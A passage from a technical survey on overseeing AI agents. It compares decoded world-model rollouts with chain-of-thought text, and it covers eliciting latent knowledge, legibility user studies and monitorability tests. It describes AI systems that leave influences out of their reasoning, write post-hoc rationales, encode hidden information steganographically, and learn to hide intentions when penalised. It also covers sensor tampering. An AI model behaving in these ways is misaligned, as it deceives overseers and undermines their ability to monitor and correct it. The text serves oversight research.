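where $Q$ is the estimated value, $N$ counts earlier visits, $c$ is a slowly changing weight and $\pi$ is the policy network's probability for the action. The agent then favours the most visited action. An action with a very low $\pi$ may get no visits at all. If so, the search has computed no outcome for it, and a rollout that the inspector makes afterwards would supply a reason that played no part in the decision. The inspector should check the visit counts first.

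He et al. found that this bias toward familiar actions helps MuZero because its model is more accurate for those actions. When they replaced the policy's probabilities with equal ones and estimated values by random rollouts in the model, the search failed completely in two of the three environments.

### Predicted readings and predicted reality

Even a perfect decoder shows only what the agent's sensors will record. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates why this matters with the SmartVault, an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The SmartVault predicts the camera's view for many possible action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

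Some sequences might lead to a theft and leave the camera showing a fake diamond. The predicted video would still be accurate, since it would match what the camera shows. Christiano and colleagues separate this predicted observation from the predicted reality, in which the diamond is gone. They argue that a model able to predict the result of such a complicated sequence must in some sense "know" about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training the model to report that knowledge.

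The obvious approach is to add a network, the reporter, and train it on questions that people can answer with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The direct translator converts the model's own information about the vault into an answer.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers throughout training if people label every example correctly. They differ when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when the answer matters most. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator fits the training data better. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

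If people label the training data by watching recordings, a probe or translator may learn what the camera will show instead of what is there. A probe for "the diamond is there" may detect "the camera will show a diamond". Labels from a simulator's true state, like those that Somniloquy's narrator uses, avoid this problem for any kind of tampering the simulator includes. On a physical robot, an inspector could cover the camera with a photograph in some episodes, keep those episodes out of the probe's training, and check whether the probe's output matches the photograph or the scene behind it. This test wouldn't cover kinds of tampering that nobody has thought of, which concern Christiano and colleagues most.

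Their argument shows that the human simulator is possible but doesn't show that it is likely. They look for a method that works in every case they can construct, and say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. The problem also arises only if the model contains the knowledge. A weaker model might predict a diamond because the camera has nearly always shown one, and it would then have no knowledge of tampering to elicit.

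### Would a readable world model be enough?

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on AI alignment (making an AI pursue what people intend), argues that inspectors may not need to recover an agent's reasons. It imagines tools that let people read and edit a very capable AI's world model while its plans and values stay opaque. The essay claims these tools would be enough, because people could then define a goal in terms of real things, such as a diamond, instead of camera readings of it.

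The essay proposes three ways to use such a goal: fine-tuning the existing AI toward it, keeping only the world model and training a new policy on it, or writing a search algorithm by hand that plans with the world model. According to the essay, one advantage of the last two is that a new policy wouldn't inherit values the old one had already formed.

The essay gives two reasons why a world model should be easier to read than values or plans. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because those concepts reflect the structure of the world. The second is that many parts of an AI have to use the world model, so its contents should have a consistent format. The essay notes that the evidence for a unified world model is mixed. For example, after researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome,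 its answers to questions about Rome didn't mention the tower.

Some of the limits in this section don't affect the argument. An unexplained value or an ambiguous goal doesn't matter if someone plans to discard the old policy. These limits matter more for fine-tuning, because the old policy stays in place and people would still need to know what it values.

Value equivalence is a more serious problem. The essay cites a theorem that an optimal agent must keep all the information relevant to its decisions, and illustrates it with a driving AI that ignores planes in the sky. But the theorem covers only the task the AI was trained on. If people wanted to give the driving AI a new goal involving planes, they couldn't specify it in terms of the AI's world model, because the model wouldn't represent planes. A commenter on the essay makes the related objection that how an AI learns its world model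 affects which concepts people can find in it.

The essay also says that a readable world model would solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. This is true, but only because a perfect reading would already include the direct translator that Christiano and colleagues don't know how to train. The essay therefore has to rely on the natural abstraction hypothesis to argue that such a reading is achievable. It also expresses less confidence about reading an AI's simulations of possible futures than about reading its store of concepts, and interpreting an imagined rollout requires reading the simulation.

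Barker and Leonetti tested a small version of the essay's second route by using translations to supply the reward for four new policies. This worked in a small, fixed room, but a translation good enough for an inspector to read may not be good enough to serve as a goal, because a more capable policy in a larger world would have more chances to exploit the translator's mistakes.

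## Testing whether people can read imagined plans

Even if an inspector correctly recovers an agent's expectations and reasons, someone still has to use them to decide whether to let the agent continue. *Learning Primitive Embodied World Models* (2025) suggests that a robot's operator could watch the predicted video in an augmented-reality display and correct the plan before the robot moves. The paper proposes this as a future application and doesn't test it. Whether this would work depends on what operators can do with such a video, which can't be determined by measuring the network.

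### Measures of legibility

A display of an agent's plan is legible if it helps people do something that they couldn't do as well without it.

| What the viewer does | Score | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the agent's next action | Accuracy, compared with viewers who have no display | The viewer copies the action that the display shows |
| Spots a plan that will fail | Share of failing plans flagged, minus share of working plans flagged | Without the subtraction, flagging every plan gives a perfect score |
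| Chooses the better of two agents | Share of correct choices | Errors that affect both agents equally go unnoticed |
| Knows when to distrust the display | Accuracy when the display is wrong, compared with having no display | A viewer who distrusts everything also does well, so correct displays need their own score |

Asking people to predict an agent's actions is a seriously flawed way to test whether they can read its imagined rollouts, because the actor's own rollout shows the next action almost at once. *RACCER* (2023) avoids this problem by removing the explanation before the test. Participants studied ten game states, along with the agent's action in each and situations in which it would have acted differently, and then predicted its actions in ten new states.

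*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) scores an explanation by how much users' accuracy changes between a round without explanations and a later round, so an explanation doesn't look useful just because the task is easy. The paper reports 2,166 responses from 39 user tests.

### Why satisfaction and confidence are not enough

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested explanations from explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* by asking 100 people to identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents on the game Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Participants saw a game position with an explanation of one agent's behaviour and picked its goal from the four, so guessing would score 25%. Everyone answered four questions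 with each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the screen areas that most influence the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although their accuracy with the sentence was close to chance. They were right in only 10 of the 48 cases where they were "very confident" about an answer based on the sentence.

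The video's success is encouraging for imagined rollouts, which also show a possible future. But the video was a real recording of agents that had no world model. Even with it, participants identified the dot-eating agent only 40.5% of the time and often mistook it for the one that hunted ghosts. The reward chart resembles the predicted rewards an inspector can read off a rollout. It helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards.

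Self-ratings may be least informative when a display is partly wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify time series, using highlights that supposedly marked the part it relied on. Each group saw highlights that overlapped with the true part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Participants' self-ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. Some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so accurate prediction doesn't prove understanding either.

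In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), users were satisfied even with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but give no useful information. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's explanations helped people judge plans more accurately but had little effect on their trust in the planner. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call for measures based on what people do. Such evidence is scarce. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

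### People looking at a world model's pictures

Singh and colleagues tested their reverse world model for DreamerV3 on 70 people. Participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a version of Crafter with invented recipes, such as one that used lava. Before each of the four episodes, the researchers had changed something in the agent's surroundings. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

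All participants saw a video of the episode and four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated image of the scene in which the agent would have taken the right action.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a needed object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed a needed object | 62% | 27% |
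| Removed a needed object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The odds of a correct answer were about five times higher with the images, and participants took no longer to answer. This is strong evidence that the images helped. But the images were decoded pictures of the scene the agent needed, not rollouts of what it expected to happen next.

The task also suited the images unusually well. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted each agent to one fixed world, so participants could find the change by comparing a picture of the familiar world with the altered one. An ordinary screenshot from training might have worked just as well, but the study had no comparison group that saw one. The researchers also made sure to include a snapshot from the moment the agent first went wrong, which a real inspector wouldn't know in advance.

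Yau and colleagues, whose belief maps record the states an agent expects to visit, report no tests with people.

The closest test of whether people can read imagined plans is very small. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, gave a video world model the actions for picking up and placing a cup, including some altered so that the real robot failed. Three volunteers watched the generated videos without knowing the real outcomes and labelled each successful, failed or unclear. By majority vote, they labelled the videos of 8 of the 15 failing actions successful.

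In the original videos, only three of the five working actions looked successful, so the volunteers flagged 40% of the working actions, compared with 47% of the failing ones. After Xu and colleagues retrained the model on examples of failure, the same volunteers flagged all 15 failing actions and none of the working ones. They agreed closely with one another and never chose "unclear", so the original videos were apparently easy to read, though often wrong about whether an action would work.

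Generated video seems more useful for comparing agents over many attempts. In *RoboScape* (2025), people judged success in imagined rollouts of a robot policy saved at several stages of training. The success rates from these judgements correlated with the simulator's at $r = 0.953$, but policies from different stages can differ a lot, which makes them easy to rank. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared four policies on three two-armed tasks at two levels of difficulty. Success rates based on people's judgements of the videos were off by an average of 12.9 points with a baseline model, which often turned failed grasps into completed ones, and 7.1 points with an improved model. Errors of this size may not change how the policies rank, but may still mislead someone about whether the next grasp will succeed.

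### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have shown people an agent's own decoded rollouts and measured whether they supervise it better than people without them. Such an experiment could run in a simulator, where the real outcome is known. Participants would watch a few seconds of real play, which would stop at a decision. What they see next would depend on their group:

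| Group | What participants see next | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No display | Nothing | Measures what people can predict from the scene |
| One rollout | One decoded rollout, picked at random | Tests the usual display |
| Grouped rollouts | One clip for each predicted outcome, with its share of 30 rollouts | Tests whether showing uncertainty helps |
| Placebo | A decoded rollout from a similar moment in another episode | Tests whether any video raises confidence |
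| Recorded future | The real future, encoded and decoded again | Measures the best result this decoder allows |

The last group matters because judges also make mistakes about real video. In *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4 judged whether robots had succeeded. It judged 81.6% of the real clips correctly, and 64.5% to 66.4% of the generated ones. Without the figure for real clips, all the errors on generated clips would look like faults of the world model.

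Each participant would judge 40 decisions, half of which lead to failure. In each half, the rollout would show the wrong outcome in a quarter of cases. (For grouped rollouts, the most common outcome counts as the one shown.) Participants would know that displays can be wrong, but not how often. They would decide whether to stop the agent and give a probability $p$ that its plan will succeed. The Brier score measures the error in that probability,

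$$
\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2,
$$

where $y$ is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. Someone who gives a failing plan a 90% chance scores 0.81, while someone who admits to having no idea and says 50% scores 0.25.

The researchers would have to report the ten wrong displays separately. A participant who believed every display would be right in 75% of cases, which might well beat the group with no display, but would be wrong every time the display was. To detect a drop in accuracy from 70% to 60% on these cases, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success, each group needs about

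$$
\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{0.1^2} \approx 353
$$

independent answers. Answers from the same person aren't independent. If their correlation is 0.1, the requirement rises to about 670 answers, or roughly 70 people per group and 350 in all.

Two shorter tests would measure the remaining abilities. In one, participants would choose between two agents after watching rollouts from both. In the other, they would predict, without a display, what an agent does in new scenes.

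Tests of imagined plans can copy some details from studies in which people grade robot videos. *SC3-Eval* (2026) presents real and generated clips in random order at the same resolution, and has annotators say whether each failure concerned the instruction, the lifting or the placing. Unclear clips need a separate category. The instructions in *Vid2World* (2025) tell judges to mark an attempt to close a drawer as failed if they can't confirm success from the view. Under that rule, a blurry video of a good plan would count as a prediction of failure.

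### 480 frames for one decision

Barker and Leonetti sampled 30 plans from each starting state in their grid world. Decoding 30 of a DreamerV3 agent's 16-step rollouts for each decision would give the inspector $30 \times 16 = 480$ frames to watch. At ten frames a second, this takes 48 seconds per decision, or over 13 hours for an episode of 1,000 decisions. Comparing the two coffee routes, which needed about 90 rollouts each, would mean watching about 2,880 frames.

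An inspector who watches one rollout can't see the uncertainty, and one who watches a few may still miss it. The short coffee route has a 30% chance of a spill, but three rollouts will all show a clean delivery 34% of the time. An outcome with a 2% probability has a 55% chance of not appearing in 30 rollouts. The inspector would need to watch 149 rollouts, or 2,384 frames, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

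To find rare events, an inspector can generate thousands of rollouts without decoding them, run a probe for the event on the latent states, and decode only the ones the probe flags. This takes less compute than decoding every rollout. For common events, the inspector can group the rollouts by outcome and watch one from each group. If 21 of 30 rollouts end in a delivery and 9 in a spill, the inspector can watch two clips labeled "70%" and "30%", which total 32 frames instead of 480. These percentages are the model's probabilities, which may differ from the real ones.

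The choice of clips can also mislead. Showing the worst rollouts helps people find failures, but a spill that occurs in 2% of rollouts will look like the expected result unless the clip is labeled with that percentage. If the agent loses no reward for breaking a vase, grouping rollouts by predicted reward would put a rollout with a broken vase among the clean deliveries.

Leaving the selection to a general-purpose AI judge is risky too. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) gave such judges the true future screens for computer tasks. In an analysis of 2,116 failed attempts, the most common problem was that the agent or the judge failed to recognise whether the task was complete. A judge with this weakness could discard the only rollout that shows the plan going wrong.

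Belief maps show many futures in one picture. Yau and colleagues' map for a taxi game overlaid every route the agent might take, and the routes narrowed to a single path as the taxi approached its goal. This works because each state has its own place on a small grid, whereas overlaying 30 camera images would produce a blur of half-transparent objects.

Some evidence suggests that showing uncertainty helps. Participants in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) predicted the behaviour of a team of agents better when the explanations included both certain and uncertain features. The comparison explanations also left out how the agents affected one another, so showing uncertainty may not account for the whole improvement.

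### Too much trust in realistic video

A decoded rollout looks like a recording even when its frames are hallucinated, and people are used to treating recordings as evidence, so they may trust it too readily. None of Xu and colleagues' volunteers chose "unclear", which is consistent with this worry, but they were judging what each video showed rather than whether they believed it.

In Towers and colleagues' experiment, people who were "very confident" after watching the video were still wrong about 40% of the time. Singh and colleagues' participants reported more trust when they saw the generated images, even though the agent failed in every scenario. One item in the questionnaire refers to "the tool", so some participants may have been rating the error report, which had become more useful.

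None of these studies varied how realistic the video looked. An experimenter could render the same rollouts both as realistic video and as plain outlines with the objects in the same positions. If people accept more wrong rollouts in the realistic version, the realism is the cause, and outlines would be the safer display even if viewers like them less.

### Predictions that have no picture

Some predictions can't be shown in decoded frames. If a robot's steps are a tenth of a second apart, a 16-step rollout covers 1.6 seconds, so a battery that will run out in an hour can affect only the critic's estimate. Other predictions concern facts that a camera doesn't record, such as whether a parcel belongs to the person about to receive it, so two rollouts with different owners could decode to identical frames.

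Yau and colleagues say their method works best for small problems that are easy to visualise. For harder ones, they suggest recording expected concepts instead of expected states. A chess program could then explain a move by showing that it is expected to lead to a pinned knight, without drawing the positions in between. A translator such as Somniloquy could put such predictions into words, if its training covered them. Either display would need the same tests as video, because people in Towers and colleagues' study found the sentences clear but learned almost nothing from them about the agent's goal.

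## Comparing imagined rollouts with chain-of-thought text

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer or act. This text can include information that a picture can't show, such as who owns a parcel or why a robot preferred one route. It can also state a goal, a reason and a rejected option, which someone inspecting a world-model agent has to reconstruct from predicted rewards or distances. But the stated reason may have played no part in the choice.

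Suppose someone tells a household robot to clear the kitchen table. The robot puts the plates in the sink and drops an opened letter that its owner wanted to keep in the bin. One version of the robot plans as LeWorldModel does, using a world model to search for actions whose predicted end state is close to a picture of an empty table. Another version runs on a language model that writes a chain of thought and then issues commands.

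The decoded rollout of the planning robot's chosen plan shows the letter in the bin. If the decoder is accurate, the robot predicted this outcome, so the letter didn't end up there by accident. The picture doesn't show whether the robot distinguishes a letter from any other piece of paper. The planner's log may show that plans that put the letter on a shelf scored almost the same, since they also leave the table empty. In that case, nothing in the objective favoured keeping the letter.

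The language model might write that the letter is open, that the owner has therefore probably read it, and that putting it on the shelf would only move the clutter. The rollout shows none of this. If the text is accurate, the owner also knows to correct the assumption that people don't want post they have already read. But the model could have picked the bin for another reason and written a plausible justification.

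| | Decoded rollout | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| What it states | Consequences | Goals, reasons and rejected options, sometimes consequences |
| Does the action depend on it? | Yes in a planner; only through training in DreamerV3; to varying degrees in world action models | Often, but models can do a growing number of tasks without it |
| How to test faithfulness | Check the decoder, replace the future, compare with events | Plant a cue, change or remove steps, reword the text |
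| How software searches it | With a probe trained for each event | With a word search or another language model |
| What training does to it | Pulls predictions toward real observations | Rewards good answers, which may not need accurate text |
| What it leaves out | Motives, and facts or events with no picture | Influences that the model doesn't put into words |

### Hints that change the answer

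Researchers test whether a chain of thought leaves out real influences on a model's answer by adding a hint to a question, selecting the cases in which the hint changes the answer, and checking whether the text mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues, reports from such experiments that models do not always mention the hints that changed their answers.

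*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the thinking text with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint influenced an open-weight reasoning model.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Readers would find the hint mentioned in 88% of these cases if they read the thinking, but in a third if they read only the answers. The 88% figure overstates how often the thinking accurately describes the hint's influence, because the study counted keywords. If the text describes the hint as unreliable and the model adopts its answer anyway, the study still counts a mention, although the text misrepresents what the hint did. The test also covers only influences that the experimenters planted.

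*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasons into models' thinking text. One insertion was an instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The inserted reasons shaped the answers, but the models didn't disclose them. A chain of thought can therefore be part of the computation, as a planner's rollout is, while a model's later account of the same choice is unreliable. The letter's owner would learn more from reading the text the robot wrote before it acted than from asking it afterwards.

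Some influences are easier to find in the text than others. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites MonitorBench, a benchmark where monitors did worse when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when a condition shaped the steps before it. If the owner tells the robot to keep anything handwritten, the robot has to check each paper for handwriting, and its text will probably mention the check. A slight preference for the nearest container could affect only the final command and never appear in the text.

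### Three ways for text to be unfaithful

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three kinds of unfaithful text, each of which needs its own test:

- In post-hoc rationalisation, the model has already settled on an answer and then writes reasons for it. Hint experiments test for this.
- The text can also serve as scaffolding. The model needs the extra computation that it performs while writing, but the words don't describe that computation. To test for this, researchers change or remove steps and check whether performance falls as it should.
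- In steganography, the exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see. If performance drops when researchers reword the text without changing its apparent meaning, the wording was doing some of the work.

The tests for scaffolding and steganography have counterparts for rollouts. Replacing a robot model's imagined future, as in the experiments on world action models, corresponds to changing the steps of an argument. For the rewording test, an inspector could decode a planner's predicted state into a picture, encode the picture again and have the planner score the result. If the ranking of plans changes a lot, the planner relied on something in the state that the picture doesn't show. Decoding and re-encoding can also damage the state, so the inspector should first measure the damage on real frames.

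A planner computes its rollouts before it chooses an action, so rationalisation has no exact counterpart there. A deployed DreamerV3 agent chooses its actions without imagined rollouts, so a rollout that an inspector generates from it can mislead about why the agent acted, much as a rationalisation can.

### Readers who miss what the text contains

Even faithful text is useful only if the person or software reading it can judge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied these requirements separately. (Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given behaviour from what it reads.)

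In Li and colleagues' first case study, a language model analysed code for security flaws. They trained a probe to detect whether the text identified a vulnerability, then removed the probe's direction from the model's internal states. Removing this direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that what the text expressed also affected the verdict.

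A jury of three language models then judged the analyses with access to the code, the chain of thought, the answer and a reference answer. It gave the right overall label 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always choosing the most common label. Across three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two human judges with the same information agreed moderately well, so at least part of the failure was due to the jury.

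The second case study used hints that cited an authority. A monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that hadn't, but so did a rule that used only the final answers. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes. The monitor's success therefore didn't show that the text was faithful or that reading it had helped.

The same separation applies to rollouts. Even if a probe confirms that a planner's rollout contains the letter, a viewer may still mistake the letter for a napkin.

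### Measurements on GPT-6 Astra

In July 2025, around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper whose subtitle calls chain-of-thought monitoring "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. TNW (2026) reports that the researchers asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results, and weigh them alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

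OpenAI uses a set of such tests from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. A model performs a task, and a second model answers a question about what it did. The question may be whether a hint changed the answer, which steps the model took, or whether the output has a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task. The score depends on two rates:

$$
\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}
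$$

A monitor that detects 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. Flagging every answer scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.25.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its language model GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor that read only the chain of thought had a lower average score for Astra than for Sol at most text lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter chains, some of them empty, that often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

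Two tests, Destructive Actions and Health Queries: Patient Opinion, remained worse even then. The experimenters' change shifted Astra's answers, but the text contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", which closely resembles rationalisation. In the Patient Opinion test, however, Astra's final answers mentioned the change more often than Sol's did. The open-weight models in the hint study showed the opposite pattern, mentioning the hint more often in their thinking than in their answers, so an inspector should read both.

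The results above come from tests in which OpenAI did not instruct the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI's caution that the findings in its overview rest largely on tests with such instructions therefore doesn't apply to them. OpenAI also found that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol, so the results don't show that Astra behaves worse. Monitors that could read the chain of thought still did substantially better than those that saw only actions.

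One possible explanation is that Astra needs its chain of thought less. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can handle this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI found that this ability rose with Astra's control over what its chain of thought contains, but is still investigating the cause. Deciding where to put a letter is easy enough that a capable model might well do it without writing anything.

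The trend isn't uniform across developers. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind calls its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models but still finds the text legible, while Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful thinking are improving in its more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so their results can't be ranked. TNW describes a public exchange in which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, who both co-wrote the 2025 position paper, disagree about Astra.

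### What a planner's rollout adds

A planner that scores rollouts chooses a plan because of its predicted end state. If the robot's log contains the rollout that ends with the letter in the bin, along with the scores of that rollout and the alternatives, the inspector has a record of the decision itself. Changing the predicted end state changes the score and can change the choice. Chain-of-thought text carries no similar guarantee, because the model may write a sentence without using it.

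An inspector can also check a rollout against events. If the planner predicts that the gripper will close on the letter, the camera shows a second later whether it did. Over thousands of predictions, the inspector can calculate an error rate for each kind of event without interpreting motives. A chain-of-thought claim that the owner has probably read the letter is harder to check. Even if the owner confirms it, the robot may not have acted on the claim.

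These advantages apply only to agents whose actions depend on their rollouts. Fast-WAM shows that a robot policy can perform well on familiar tasks without imagining any future when it acts, so a rollout's existence doesn't show that the action depended on it. The decoded picture can also misrepresent the predicted state. If the decoder draws the letter on a shelf when the predicted state puts it in the bin, the planner's scores are unaffected, but the inspector misunderstands the plan.

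An imagined rollout that matches what happens confirms the forecast but doesn't show why the agent acted. The robot could correctly predict that the letter would land in the bin whether it took the letter for rubbish, had a goal image that gave it no reason to keep the letter, or was rewarded for destroying post.

The inspector can separate such motives by changing the scene. If the language model wrote that it discarded the letter because the letter was open, the inspector can give it a sealed one. If the model discards that too, the stated reason was at best incomplete. With the planning robot, the inspector can put a tray for post on the shelf and add it to the goal picture. If the robot now uses the tray, its earlier choice probably came from a goal that didn't include post, not from a preference for destroying letters.

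The hint test also works here. Suppose a note on the fridge says rubbish collection is today, and the language-model robot bins the letter in 80 of 100 trials with the note and 30 of 100 without it. The note then accounts for about 50 of the 80. If the chain of thought never mentions the collection, it leaves out the most common cause. The planning robot could show the same shift, but its decoded rollouts would look the same with and without the note's influence, so they wouldn't reveal the cause either.

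Comparing a robot's rollout with its text can also reveal errors. If the letter goes on the shelf in the text but in the bin in the rollout, at least one of them is wrong, and the robot can stop before it acts. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the model that writes the text may only be describing the rollout it received. In Wu and colleagues' robot, a language model describes the rollouts and uses those descriptions to pick a plan, so both the rollouts and the text can affect the choice.

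### Searching the records

Software can quickly find every mention of "letter" in a million chains of thought. To find letters in imagined rollouts, an inspector needs labelled examples to train a probe, and then a new probe for each kind of object. Text is also far more convenient for finding events that nobody anticipated, because a language model can read it and answer an open question, such as whether the robot discarded anything of value.

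Searching a chain of thought for particular words depends on the model continuing to use ordinary language. In one of OpenAI's coding tests, Astra's wording was mildly euphemistic and somewhat more ambiguous than Sol's. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI added "plain-language interpretations" when it published examples of misaligned agents' chains of thought, presumably because the originals were hard to follow. They recommend that developers publish a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Text that has to be interpreted loses some of its advantage over a latent state, but it is still a much easier starting point.

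Outsiders often can't search the original text. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows users only summaries of its models' reasoning, and Google's Vertex AI displays the full thinking in its console but returns only a signed code to programs. Li and colleagues point out that a summary may remove hesitation and self-correction, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the robot first wrote that the letter might be important and then dismissed the thought, a summary could omit the part its owner most needs. Outsiders similarly need access to a world model's weights and states, without which they see only the videos the developer chooses to render.

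### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a language model for its answers and actions. This training improves the chain of thought only as far as doing so helps the model earn reward, and it doesn't require the text to describe the model's computation. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers also penalise certain content in the text, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. A robot penalised for writing about throwing away post could stop writing about it but keep doing it. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that Astra's chain of thought was under no significant direct pressure of this kind, so avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep the text informative.

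By contrast, a world model's prediction loss rises if the model predicts that the letter stays on the table and the next observation shows it in the bin, whether or not that outcome is desirable. As long as a penalty for discarded letters trains only the policy, the world model is still trained to predict the discarded letter accurately. This is perhaps the best argument for expecting rollouts to remain informative as agents become more capable.

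This protection isn't automatic, though. If developers train the world model and decoder on people's ratings of the rendered video, training can push both networks to show tidier outcomes because those get better ratings. Somniloquy's translation loss can also reshape the agent's states if engineers let its gradients reach the agent. And when a model like MuZero's is trained only to predict reward, value and the agent's own policy, nothing in its training pushes it to represent a letter that affects none of the three. An inspector using a decoder, probe or translator as a check should therefore keep its outputs out of the agent's training.

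### Language models that reason in latent vectors

Some experimental language models do their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words. Davies and Bearman report that no leading commercial model is confirmed to work this way. Media reports claim that Astra uses a "looped transformer", which can do more internal processing before each word, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

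In Coconut, a research method, the model's final hidden state becomes its next input, so no word is chosen in between:

$$
z_{k+1} = F(x, z_1, \dots, z_k), \qquad \text{word scores for } z_k = W_U z_k
$$

Here $x$ is the question, $F$ is the language model up to its last layer, and each $z_k$ is one latent reasoning step. The sequence continues without new observations, as an imagined rollout does, but its steps don't have to predict a future state of the world. The model normally uses the matrix $W_U$ to turn hidden states into words, and an inspector can apply it to the latent steps too. A JEPA's latent states have no built-in connection to a vocabulary.

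In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) used this method on small models trained with Coconut or a related technique, CODI. In one problem, the model had to work out how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The highest-scoring words for Coconut's latent steps included 30, 40 and 70, which are the minutes spent on crosswords, on sudokus and in total.

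For each problem, a search program looked for a complete known solution among the ten highest-scoring words at each step. It found one in 65% to 93% of the correctly answered problems and 24% to 36% of the others. Solutions from unrelated problems turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the word lists were not so long that any solution would match. In most of the models, the vectors mainly stored intermediate results, and the search had to take the other numbers from the question.

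Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that doesn't need a known solution. They guess which calculation a latent step contains, change a number in the question and check whether the decoded result changes accordingly. If the question is changed so that each crossword takes 12 minutes, for example, the decoded 30 should become 36. For the smaller Coconut model, this confirmed a full line of reasoning in 67% of correct answers when all three checks of every step had to succeed, and in 93% when one check per step was enough. The results show that the vectors track the calculation, but not that the final answer depends on them.

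Models that reason in latent steps may not depend on those steps for their answers. On two sets of logic problems, they almost always gave the same answer when researchers removed all the latent steps. Comparable models that reasoned in text needed 47% to 98% of their steps to reach the same answer. On arithmetic problems, the latent-reasoning models did need at least some of their steps.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped reasoning steps between questions in four larger models. Accuracy fell from 63–75% to 24–43% when the steps were text, but changed by at most 3.4 percentage points when they were Coconut's vectors. They conclude that the vectors are placeholders rather than reasoning. However, swapped text may contain the other question's answer, which the model could copy, so the contrast may exaggerate how much the models use text to reason.

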